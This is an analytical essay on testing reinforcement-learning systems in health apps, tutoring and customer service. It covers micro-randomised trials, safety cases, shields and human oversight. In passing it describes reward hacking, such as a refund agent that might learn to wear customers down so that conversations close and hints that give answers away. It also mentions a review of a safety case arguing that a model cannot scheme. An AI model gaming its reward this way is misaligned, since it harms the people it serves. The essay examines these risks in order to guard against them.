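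Most published work stays on the lower rungs of Zhao's ladder. In acute care, researchers typically train a policy on one or two intensive-care databases and report how well it would have done. Studies of health messages randomise people more often, but tend to measure behaviour over the next few hours or days. Zhao wants researchers to state the highest rung each study has reached, and wants stronger evidence for policies that act more directly or whose effects are harder to undo. The ladder is one researcher's proposal, and it does not specify how strong the evidence on each rung must be.

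### What each kind of trial can show

In a silent trial, the policy runs on live data but clinicians don't see its recommendations. Researchers can check whether laboratory results reach the system in time, how often the policy's recommendations differ from the doctors' decisions, and how many alerts it would have sent. This is an inexpensive way to find faults before they can hurt anyone, but it can't show whether the policy benefits patients, because their care doesn't change.

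A simple comparison of people's behavior before and after a policy starts can mislead. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early results for a walking app in which an RL algorithm decided when to send suggestions. Seven of the first eight participants walked more in the half hour after a decision time than they had in a first week without suggestions, and the average gain was 125 steps. But there was no control group, so better weather or the app's other features could explain the change.

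A micro-randomised trial solves this problem for individual decisions. At each decision time, researchers randomly assign the person to get a message or not, then compare what happens next with and without a message. A person with two decision times a day for ten weeks takes part in 140 small experiments.

The analysis needs care when an RL algorithm sets the odds. Take an invented reminder to brush one's teeth. On half of all mornings a patient is doing well and brushes for 100 seconds with or without a message. On the other half she is struggling, and brushes for 38 seconds with a message and 28 without. The algorithm has begun to notice this, so it sends a message on 20% of the good mornings and 80% of the bad ones. Her average brushing time is then

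- with a message, 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 38 = 50.4 seconds
- without a message, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 28 = 85.6 seconds.

The messages seem harmful, although they never are. To correct this, researchers weight each morning by 1/p, where p is the probability the algorithm gave to the choice it made. The averages become 69 and 64 seconds, which gives the true average gain of 5 seconds. The correction works only if the software stores every probability and none is zero.

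A micro-randomised trial measures a message's effect soon after it arrives, so it can miss annoyance that builds slowly until people delete the app. An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person to one policy for the whole period, so its result includes the effects of annoyance, dropouts and the algorithm's early mistakes. The conclusions researchers can draw from it depend on what the other group gets.

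### How much the learning added

The Boston trial of messages about diabetes tablets, called REINFORCE, had no comparison group that got unpersonalised messages. Its gain of 13.6 percentage points depends heavily on the adjustment for differences between the groups. The unadjusted gain was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval of about −9 to 22 when calculated from the published standard deviations. Lauffenburger and colleagues grouped the 29 patients who got messages by how they responded, and 16 fell into a group that took their tablets equally well whatever the type of message. If that is right, the algorithm had nothing to personalise for more than half of the 29. The largest gain was in the 34 patients with moderately raised blood sugar, but it is given as 36.6 points in the abstract and 33.6 in the results section.

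DIAMANTE, the larger trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, gives stronger evidence because one group got random messages. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* covers 168 people over 24 weeks. When an RL algorithm chose the messages, participants' daily step counts rose by an average of 3.6 steps each day (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.78). By the end they were walking about 600 more steps a day, a rise of 19%. With random messages, the count rose by only 0.35 steps each day. The trial therefore estimates the algorithm's added effect at 3.26 steps each day (1.60 to 4.92).

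That estimate is less certain than its interval would indicate. Each day, both groups could get one message about their step count and one to motivate them, but "no message" was also an option, and the algorithm learned to choose it rarely. Based on the published shares, its group got about 1.85 messages a day and the random group about 1.56. Always sending both messages might have produced some of the gain, but no group tested that rule. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the statistical model gave each participant her own starting level but gave everyone in a group the same trend.

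The trial may also have overstated the algorithm's effect because of how it counted steps. Participants used their own phones, with no instructions on how to carry them, and the algorithm's group had the fewest days of missing data (14 on average, compared with 20 for random messages and 26 for only the weekly question about mood). People in that group may have carried their phones more often, in which case some of the extra steps were ones they had always taken but their phones had not recorded.

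The benefit also varied by how people were recruited. Among the 63 people recruited from public clinics in San Francisco, the algorithm's group did clearly better than the others, but among the 105 recruited online, it did not do significantly better than either comparison group. The trial had aimed for 276 people before the pandemic disrupted recruitment. DIAMANTE is still better evidence than REINFORCE that the learning helps, and it justifies repeating the trial with a stronger comparison group and standard step counters.

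Policies are easier to try on people in education, because software can assign them at random, as in the university course described earlier, and one poor hint does little harm. Gazi and colleagues distinguish two uses of RL in education. In adaptive experiments, the algorithm steers each new student towards the lesson that has worked best so far. In adaptive interventions, such as tutoring systems, it makes many decisions about the same student. An adaptive experiment can help researchers choose between lessons, but it does not test a tutor that keeps adapting.

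The bandit in the online tutoring system earned part of its reward when students succeeded on a second attempt. A hint that almost gives away the answer could make success more likely while teaching very little. A test a week later, without hints, would be a fairer measure of what students had learned.

### From toothbrush records to a live trial

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease, who use it with an electric toothbrush that records their brushing. Twice a day, an hour before each user usually brushes, an RL algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. The reward is based on brushing quality, measured in seconds, and adjusted for the effect of today's prompts on later days.

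The developers tested the algorithm in stages. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* reports that they began with 28 days of brushing records from 32 people who had received no messages. Those records could show how people brush but not how they respond to a prompt, so the designers also relied on experts in dental and behavioural health. In spring 2023 they ran a pilot with 10 people, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and included 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days.

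Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, examined whether the algorithm had learned anything. For a given situation, they tracked the predicted advantage of sending a prompt over not sending one, divided by the uncertainty of that prediction. Random choices can make this ratio rise over time, just as learning can, so they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation and compared how the ratio changed in the real trial and in the simulations.

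The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening for people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning for people who were already brushing for about 100 seconds and using the app. For poor brushers in the morning who had already had several prompts, the results showed a convincing upward line, but simulations showed that it was no different from chance. Without the simulations, the team could easily have reported it as a success. The positive findings also call for some caution, because the team looked at 16 situations and each one was another opportunity for a false positive.

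The team also used simulation to compare the single policy that Oralytics learned from everyone's data with a separate policy for each patient. A shared policy could unfairly favour the typical user. Simulated patients brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds under the shared policy and 69.4 seconds under separate ones. Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but a gain of 0.3 seconds is tiny. At the 25th percentile of brushing time, the results were practically equal, so sharing did no visible harm to simulated patients who brushed poorly.

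Everyone in the main trial had the app, so the data can show the effect of a prompt but not whether the app improves brushing compared with having no app. The team left the main health analysis to a separate paper and planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

### People as test subjects

An algorithm that explores will sometimes give a person an option it rates as probably worse. The ethical objection is that this uses the person to improve the service for others. In the Oralytics toothbrushing trial, about five people joined every two weeks and the algorithm learned from all of them, so later participants got a policy based partly on earlier participants' brushing.

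Defenders of trials can reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone randomises. If nobody knows whether an evening prompt helps, sending it to everybody is also an experiment, but one that is hard to learn from. This is a good answer for reminders, but it fails when doctors already have an effective treatment, because exploration would then mean withholding that treatment from some patients.

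Clinical trials protect the people a policy is tried on in several ways, the first of which is consent. A review board at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the Oralytics protocol and its consent procedures, and participants had to agree to the collection of data on their brushing at home for ten weeks. In DIAMANTE, people gave consent in English or Spanish after learning what the app does and how often it would send messages, and they could stop the messages at any time by texting "STOP" or "PARAR". A consent form for exploration should cover more than data collection. It should also explain that chance decides some of the messages and that the algorithm learns from each participant partly for the benefit of others.

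Entry rules also limit who gets the chance to consent. Oralytics was designed for marginalised people, but its trial excluded anyone who was not fluent in English, had no home Wi-Fi, or had a routine too irregular for steady data collection. The results may not apply to some of the people who most need help with oral health.

Limits on the probabilities protect people during the trial. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Oralytics team checked that the probability of a prompt stayed within fixed bounds. Suppose the bounds were 0.2 and 0.8. Over 140 decisions, a person for whom prompts seemed useless would still get at least 28 on average, and a person for whom they seemed ideal would miss at least 28. The bounds prevent an early mistake from becoming permanent, and they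 keep the probabilities away from zero, which the weighting by 1/p requires. The drawback is that those 28 decisions go against the algorithm's estimate of what is best for the person. That is acceptable for toothbrushing prompts, but few doctors would accept it for insulin doses.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the Oralytics trial, requires the researchers it funds to register a trial's design in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. The team therefore could not improvise changes to the Oralytics algorithm while it ran, and had to decide beforehand how to handle failures.

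These backup plans are called fallback methods, and Oralytics needed all three of its own. Each morning the system made a schedule of prompts for the days ahead and stored it on the participant's phone. The RL service went down for two days in November and two days in January, and the phones of 23 and then 24 participants followed the stored schedule. If the system could not make a schedule, it chose prompts by coin toss. The algorithm did not learn from data that arrived damaged or late. A coin toss is a reasonable fallback for a reminder, but a system that sets drug doses would have to return to the standard treatment.

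The monitoring guidelines sort problems by urgency. A red problem, such as a flood of messages, affects participants or ruins the data, and staff must fix it at once. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or choosing properly. Staff must record a green problem so that analysts can allow for it later. The guidelines also cover MiWaves, a trial of an RL app for 122 young adults that aims to reduce cannabis use. In both trials, staff never found the algorithm sending an unreasonable number of prompts or going outside its probability bounds.

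Most of the problems that did occur were ordinary software faults. Early in the Oralytics trial, a central program did not wait long enough for the schedules and sent some participants blank ones. Another fault spoiled the data of 7 of the 79 participants. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list did not change, and one person got the decision meant for another. Tests on old records would probably not have revealed any of these faults, which is a strong practical argument for trying a policy on a few people first.

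A trial also needs a stopping rule, which states in advance what results would end it early. In many trials, an independent data and safety monitoring board watches the results while the researchers stay blind to them. The rule has to allow for repeated checks, because a board that checks the results every week and reacts to any result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time will eventually stop a harmless trial. A learning algorithm makes the board's job harder because harm in the first month may come from exploration that is about to end, or from a mistake the algorithm has learned and will keep making.

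Companies also randomise people, in A/B tests, usually without an outside ethics review or a public record of what they planned to measure. T-Tech's eight-day test of its chat agent is an example from customer service. These tests are a problem because customers may bear risks they don't know about, and companies have little reason to publish tests that went badly. The random assignment itself is no worse in a company than in a hospital. It would be odd to object when a company tries a new agent on half its customers but not when it switches all of them overnight.

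A notice and an easy route to a human are probably enough when someone asks about a referral bonus, but people should be able to refuse when the advice is about debts or medical bills. In both cases, a company could adopt the simpler practices of clinical trials by writing down its main outcome and stopping rule beforehand and keeping the old system ready as a fallback.

### Slow trials and stand-in outcomes

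Developers often object that trials take too long, and a US trial of therapy for chronic back pain gives them some support. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) planned to compare two ways of treating 320 veterans. One group would get the standard ten weekly hour-long sessions of therapy by telephone. Everyone in the other group would start with an hour-long session, and each week an RL algorithm would recommend another hour, a 15-minute call or an automated call. Results were expected in winter 2019, but *JAMA Internal Medicine* published them in 2022, six years after the plan.

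Technology and patients both change while a policy is being tried. Gazi and colleagues describe four deployments of the HeartSteps walking app, first to inactive adults, then twice to people with high blood pressure and finally to people with obesity. A result from one version may be a poor guide to the next. But the delay depends more on the outcome being measured than on the method. The Oralytics toothbrushing trial took only ten months because brushing data arrive every day.

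Supporters of trials can also answer that a trial of an online algorithm tests a way of learning, which may stay useful after the best messages have changed. This answer is only partly convincing, because the policy that exists on the last day of a trial has barely been tested, and the same algorithm might have learned a different policy from other patients. The Oralytics team addressed the second problem by making the probability of sending a prompt vary smoothly with the prompt's predicted advantage, so that similar trials would be more likely to end with similar policies. If a developer freezes and sells the final policy, the trial has tested the process that produced it, and a buyer could reasonably ask for a further comparison to test the policy itself.

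The more serious objection concerns what trials measure. REINFORCE measured tablets taken, DIAMANTE measured steps and Oralytics measured brushing, and in each case the algorithm's reward was based on the same behaviour the researchers were studying. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use, but its reward was based on engagement with the app and its prompts. The salt trial's reward for opening the app had the same weakness.

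The pain trial shows how to avoid this. Its algorithm learned from patients' daily step counts, but the researchers planned to judge it by how much pain interfered with patients' lives after three and six months, so they could detect whether it got people walking without making their lives easier. They also designed the trial to show non-inferiority, which means the new treatment passes only if the confidence interval rules out a result worse than a limit set in advance. This design suits RL systems meant to save staff time. In simulations, the pain algorithm achieved 93% of the usual improvement in physical activity with 44% of the therapists' time, but only a trial with real patients could show whether that estimate was too optimistic.

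When the real goal is years away, researchers can combine several early measures into a score that predicts it. This requires older data on both the early measures and the final outcome. The prediction can also become less accurate once an algorithm is used to raise the score. For example, walking may predict heart health less well in people who walk because of repeated phone prompts than in people who chose to walk on their own.

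Longer trials are possible for everyday behaviour. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes plans for ADAPT, a trial that will follow 150 patients in cardiac rehabilitation for about 36 weeks, half of them with the RL system. After a baseline period of about a week, that half's activity suggestions will be randomised at even odds for a week before the algorithm takes over. Even this trial will be too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the roughly 75 patients with the RL system came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 4%, by the rule of three. A developer who launched the system after such a result would need to keep counting harms among its users.

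## The view that developers must argue a safety case

Staff who count harms after a launch have to know which harms to look for. Statistical guarantees and trials do not identify those harms, so a system can pass both if nobody thought of the most important danger. Safety engineers therefore begin by searching for hazards, then ask the developer to argue that the system is acceptably safe given those hazards.

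The developer writes a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For each hazard, the developer states a requirement that would control it, a design measure meant to meet the requirement, and evidence that the measure works. A high-confidence guarantee or a trial can supply some of that evidence, so this view mostly complements the other two by helping developers decide what to test.

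Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, make the argument for medicine, using the example of the AI Clinician, the RL policy for treating sepsis. Patients lose some fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so the policy might recommend more fluid for a patient who, as a doctor can see, already has too much. The policy also does not use the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), against usual practice. More records of the same kind would not reveal the first problem, because they would all lack the measurement, so someone who knows the ward has to identify it.

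### From hazard to deployed policy in six stages

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a process for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, such as scans marked as showing cancer or not. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

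| Stage | Main task | What changes for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its setting, and decide which safety requirements fall on the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into requirements that engineers can build to and test | They cover sequences of actions |
| 3. Data | Show that the training data suit the setting | A training plan replaces the fixed dataset |
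| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and test them | The development log includes the reward |
| 5. Verification | Have a separate team test the model where it might be unsafe | Tests look beyond the reward, for signs of reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the whole system and log its errors | The log covers the states leading up to each error |

The second and third stages change most. A requirement for supervised learning can apply to a single output. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system, whose boxes around pedestrians must be no more than 10% larger than necessary. An RL policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation it faces next, so a requirement has to cover the whole run. For example, ten reminders to take a tablet in one afternoon are harmful, even though a single reminder is not.

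The policy also produces much of its own training data by acting, so there is no finished dataset to inspect. Instead, the developer writes a plan for where the policy will practise, how each practice run will start and end, and what the team will record. If the policy practises in a simulator, the developer has to show that the simulator behaves like the real world and covers the conditions of use. For a health app, those conditions would include patients ignoring messages or losing their phones.

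Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle, so their example shows how the stages fit together but not how well they work in a clinic or a call centre. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its load, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 16 steps in the zones and hit an obstacle in about 8% of missions. The verification team's 500 random trials gave similar results. But the team also ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, using a plan the developers had not seen. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23 steps, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage.

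This is a good argument for separate testers, although the numbers are less conclusive than they look. With 1,000 trials, the 95% interval around 60.2% runs from about 57% to 63%, so the pass could be luck. So could the failure on that requirement in the 250 harder trials, where the interval runs from about 51% to 64%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the test results include only averages, and an average of 16 could include many missions that took more than 20.

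The formulas for a further mathematical check also contain a mistake. As printed, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The results suggest that the team ran the check correctly and made the mistake when writing it up. The same mistake in the specification of a live system could lead to the system being approved for behaviour the check was meant to rule out.

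### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested the approach more closely in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, by applying the original AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Guided by expert clinicians and the medical literature, they described four ways to give a patient far too little or too much of the two treatments. They then counted how often each occurred at 984,269 decision points in intensive-care records.

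| Hazardous choice | Decision points where it could arise | Clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

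The AI Clinician's original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The team added a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for every recorded decision that matched one of the four descriptions, and retrained the policy. Clinicians had made a hazardous choice at 21,489 decision points. (The counts in the table add up to 1,000 more, presumably because some choices match two descriptions.) The original policy would have made one at 20,079 and the retrained policy at 18,929.

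The retrained policy therefore made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians, but about half of that improvement was already present in the original policy. The penalty removed 1,150 hazardous choices, just under 6% of the original policy's total, and left almost 19,000.

An algorithm will still recommend a penalized action if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Suppose that survival earns 100 points and death loses 100. A patient whose chance of survival is p then has an expected score of 200p − 100, so a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a loss of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. If the algorithm estimates from the records that a hazardous choice improves survival by more than that, it still recommends the choice.

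Records can mislead in this way. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill. Such patients tend to do well anyway, so leaving their low blood pressure untreated could look like good treatment. A larger penalty would deter more of these choices, but with any finite penalty the decision still depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

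Excluding all of them would also be a mistake. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and the records probably include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. An unknown share of the clinicians' "hazardous" choices was therefore correct, so the comparison favors the policy more than it should. Festor and colleagues conclude that the retrained policy is safer without losing much performance. That conclusion is based on estimates from old records under two different rewards, so it is much less reliable than the counts.

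### Penalties, constraints and shields

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes penalties from two other ways to make an RL system safer. The first is constrained optimisation, which keeps the cost separate from the reward. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

E[R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + …] subject to E[C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + …] ≤ d,

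where C is the cost of each step, such as 1 for a hazardous choice and 0 for any other, and d is the limit. A common method raises the weight on the cost during training while the total is above d and lowers it when the total is below. The designer has to say in advance what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable. That is easier to discuss with a doctor than the size of a penalty, since "at most one hazardous choice per hundred patients" means something on a ward and "30 points" does not.

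However, the limit applies to an average, so a limit of one hazardous choice per hundred patients could be met even if one patient in every thousand received ten. A policy that stayed within the limit in training may also exceed it with new patients, so the Seldonian algorithms add a test on held-out data.

A shield is stricter, because it blocks a forbidden action before the system carries it out. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both types must predict the later effects of an action. An insulin dose works for hours and can't be undone, so the shield must block any dose that would make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The designer therefore needs a list of forbidden states and a model of how actions lead to them. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless,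 the shield gives no protection against it.

When certainty is impossible, a shield can permit an action as long as the lowest achievable risk of disaster over the next few steps stays below a threshold. But the total risk over those steps can still exceed the threshold, because the shield recalculates the risk at every step. For example, if the threshold is 10% over four steps and an action carries an 8% risk each time, taking the action once is within the threshold. If nothing goes wrong, the shield will allow it again, and a policy that takes it four times runs a risk of 1 − 0.92<sup>4</sup>, or 28%.

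Strict shields can also block useful actions. In the article's simulation of a delivery drone, a shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly around some buildings, which lowered its reward. With shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5%, the drone could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and received more reward than with the strict shield or no shield. In the sepsis example, a shield without exceptions would block the high doses that a few patients need.

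Simple rules can work as a shield without a detailed model. *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes such a shield for digital therapeutics, which are apps that deliver treatment. A model predicts how the patient will respond to each exercise, and a planner, which may use RL or ordinary optimisation, chooses among those that pass rules set by clinicians. In a simulation of 100 patients with depression over 56 days, this system never crossed the safety thresholds, while a simpler policy that always chose whatever had given the best long-term results crossed them in more than half of the runs. The simpler policy had no safety rules but also ignored the patient's current state, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Rim, who works for a company in Seoul, designed both the system and the virtual patients, and presents the results as purely illustrative. They show that the software enforces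 its rules, but the simulation did not test whether those rules would protect real patients.

A shield is the best choice when software can recognise the forbidden action from data it already has, such as a dose above the maximum. For harms that depend on context, designers have to use constraints or penalties instead and expect some failures. A safety case should record which hazards belong to each group.

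### An illustration: an agent that issues refunds

In an invented example, a food-delivery company wants an RL-trained chat agent to refund up to £30 for missing or spoiled orders. The main claim of its safety case is that the agent is acceptably safe for this task in one country, in one language and with one version of the model.

To find the hazards, the company can draw on *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), which adapts an established engineering method to RL. Analysts ask what would happen if the system failed to take each action when needed, took it when it should not, took it at the wrong time, or took it to the wrong extent. The four rows below apply these questions to refunds.

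| Hazard | Requirement | Design measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who is owed a refund does not get one | This happens to at most 1 in 500 valid claims | After a second refusal, a person takes over | Staff follow up 1,500 valid claims and find no failures |
| The agent refunds an order that arrived intact | Losses stay below a monthly limit | A shield caps refunds per account | Testers submit false claims |
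| The agent confirms a refund before the payment has gone through | No confirmation precedes the payment | Ordinary software sends the confirmation | Engineers simulate late and failed payments |
| The agent pays too much or pays twice | Refunds never exceed the price paid | A shield checks the order record first | Testers try to trigger double payments |

The figure of 1,500 claims comes from the rule of three, since 3/1,500 is 1 in 500. The requirement for a handover after a second refusal applies to the sequence of refusals, because each one might look reasonable on its own.

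The first hazard is the hardest to control. A shield can check a payment against an order record, but it cannot check whether the soup was cold. A reward that counts conversations closed without a human could make this hazard worse. A conversation also closes when the customer gives up, so the agent may learn to wear customers down. The company has a direct financial interest in controlling the second and fourth hazards and much less in controlling the first, so a reviewer should examine the first row most closely.

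### Paperwork and missing hazards

Critics object that safety cases can become mere paperwork, especially when a developer writes one mainly to satisfy a legal duty to manage risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Another concern is confirmation bias, since people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among the standard criticisms, along with poor guidance on how to build a good argument.

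Senczyszyn and colleagues illustrate the problem, although they were presenting a method of hazard analysis, not a full safety case. They required a simulated drone to keep at least 25 centimetres from obstacles. It came closer than that to a single tree even without wind, and in a light wind it failed in one of 20 flights. Although their method was careful, they conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to that strength, which contradicts their own results.

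One reply is that searching for hazards works against the bias. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) points out that analysts doing hazard analysis are trying to show that hazards exist, so the evidence they collect is less likely to make the system look safer than it is. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and asks developers to search systematically for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and to consider a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. For the refund agent, the countercase might begin with customers who write poorly in the company's language and give up after one refusal.

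Outside reviewers are another defence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the AI company's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved doubts. Such faults in a leading developer's case are worrying, but the reviewers could find them because the argument was written down. By contrast, the team that assessed the AI Clinician included some of its creators and two people who helped create AMLAS.

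There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges this and adds that most practitioners consider them effective, but this is weak support because the practitioners are judging their own work. A better sign is whether the process changes anything. In the vehicle example it halted a model that had passed its ordinary tests, and in the sepsis study it led to a new reward. If a company cannot name anything its safety case changed, the charge that it is just paperwork is probably fair.

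The second objection is that lists of hazards are never complete. Festor and colleagues say that a finished sepsis system would need to cover many more than four hazards, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. They also did not test the system in use. Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that their method may miss rare hazards. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are already correct, so if a hazard is missing from them, the developer could complete all six stages without noticing.

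The refund table has such a gap. A customer might write that the restaurant sent the wrong dish, that it contained nuts and that she is having trouble breathing. An agent that promptly refunded her £12 would meet every requirement in the table, even if it ignored her symptoms. A customer service worker might have thought of this case sooner than an engineer, which is a reason to involve customer service workers in the search.

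Supporters of safety cases answer that the list should stay open. Habli and colleagues argue that a case written once before launch cannot be enough, because an adaptive system changes the setting it works in and so undermines the assumptions behind the case. For instance, doctors may start to rely on its advice. They want a dynamic case that developers revise with data from actual use. This is reasonable for harms that are rare and recoverable, but it would not protect the first customer with a nut allergy. The agent therefore also needs a general rule to pass any mention of illness to a person.

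### A record of what the system optimises

A dynamic safety case needs a record of what has changed, including, for an RL system, any changes to the reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed Reward Reports for this purpose, to complement existing documents that describe a system's data and model. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a template with six sections, which cover the system's basic details, goals, relations with the people and institutions affected, technical design, evaluation and maintenance.

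The section on goals separates performance metrics, which designers use to train or tune the system, from oversight metrics, which the developer monitors but leaves out of the reward. For the refund agent, the share of conversations closed without a human might be a performance metric, and the share of valid claims refused might be an oversight metric. The developer has to explain why the share of valid claims refused is not part of the reward. Other questions cover known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and whether users can contest a decision. The maintenance section lists events that will trigger a review and contains a log of every change and the reason for it.

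Gilbert and colleagues completed a report for BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot, which collected users' feedback on its answers for later updates. They treat this feedback as a kind of reward, whether or not the developer calls the training RL. Completing the report raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and what output would lead the company to take the chatbot offline.

A Reward Report contains no argument that the reward is safe, and a company could fill in every section and still train its agent to wear customers down. But the report makes that choice easier to find. If the company lists a rise in abandoned claims as a trigger for review, its staff have to reopen the safety case when more customers give up, even if the agent's reward is still improving.

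## Whether a qualified person must stand between the system and the public

Most safety cases depend on a person at some point. For instance, a member of staff takes over from the refund agent after a second refusal, and a doctor can ignore a dose that the AI Clinician recommends. Many professionals would go further and require a clinician, teacher or trained customer service agent to approve whatever reaches the public, or at least to be able to override it. Their opponents reply that many people have no doctor or tutor, and that these people would benefit more from monitored direct access.

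### Why professionals want the final say

Both sides have argued over a pilot in Utah, where an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, sees great potential in AI but warned that "without physician input, it also poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told the same outlet that patients who come for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then judges whether the drug is to blame. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system went live, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s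 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The best argument for this view is that a professional can know things the system does not. Even the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilot, accepts this. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a patient's full health record may include recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. A pharmacy record shows only which drugs the patient collected.

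In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to education. Their tool helps human tutors during online maths lessons. It gives an existing language model instructions based on how experienced teachers think through pupils' mistakes, and the researchers describe no RL training of their own. When a tutor clicks a button, the tool suggests three replies, and the tutor can edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. The pupil never sees the tool. The researchers leave the choice to tutors because tutors know the pupil and the curriculum, and because a language model on its own tends to repeat the same few teaching strategies.

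In their trial, 388 randomly chosen tutors out of 783 had the tool for about seven weeks. The 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time with these tutors and 62% of the time with the others, a gain of 4 percentage points (with a likely range of roughly 1 to 7, judging by the published standard error). Among lower-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Some tutors found the suggestions too advanced for the pupil's age and simplified them, which is the kind of correction a person in between is supposed to make. The trial found no significant gain in end-of-year maths scores, its original main outcome. But most pupils had few lessons with the tool and moved between tutors who had it and tutors who did not, so a gain would have been hard to detect.

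*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer service agents who answered technical questions for a business software company. Some got a tool that suggested replies. Its maker had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on past chats, then trained it further by a process similar to RLHF. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with the tool, and the less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The company introduced the tool gradually and managers decided who got it when, so the comparison is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that giving agents the final decision on replies makes customers less likely to receive wrong or irrelevant answers.

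Both studies are good evidence for giving such tools to professionals, but much weaker evidence for requiring a professional, because neither included pupils or customers who dealt with the AI alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

### Doctors who follow the computer's dose

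A professional protects the public only if she judges the system's advice for herself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it enough, can keep her from doing so. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how far doctors' decisions moved when they saw recommendations from the AI Clinician, the RL policy for sepsis. Some of the policy's creators worked on the study.

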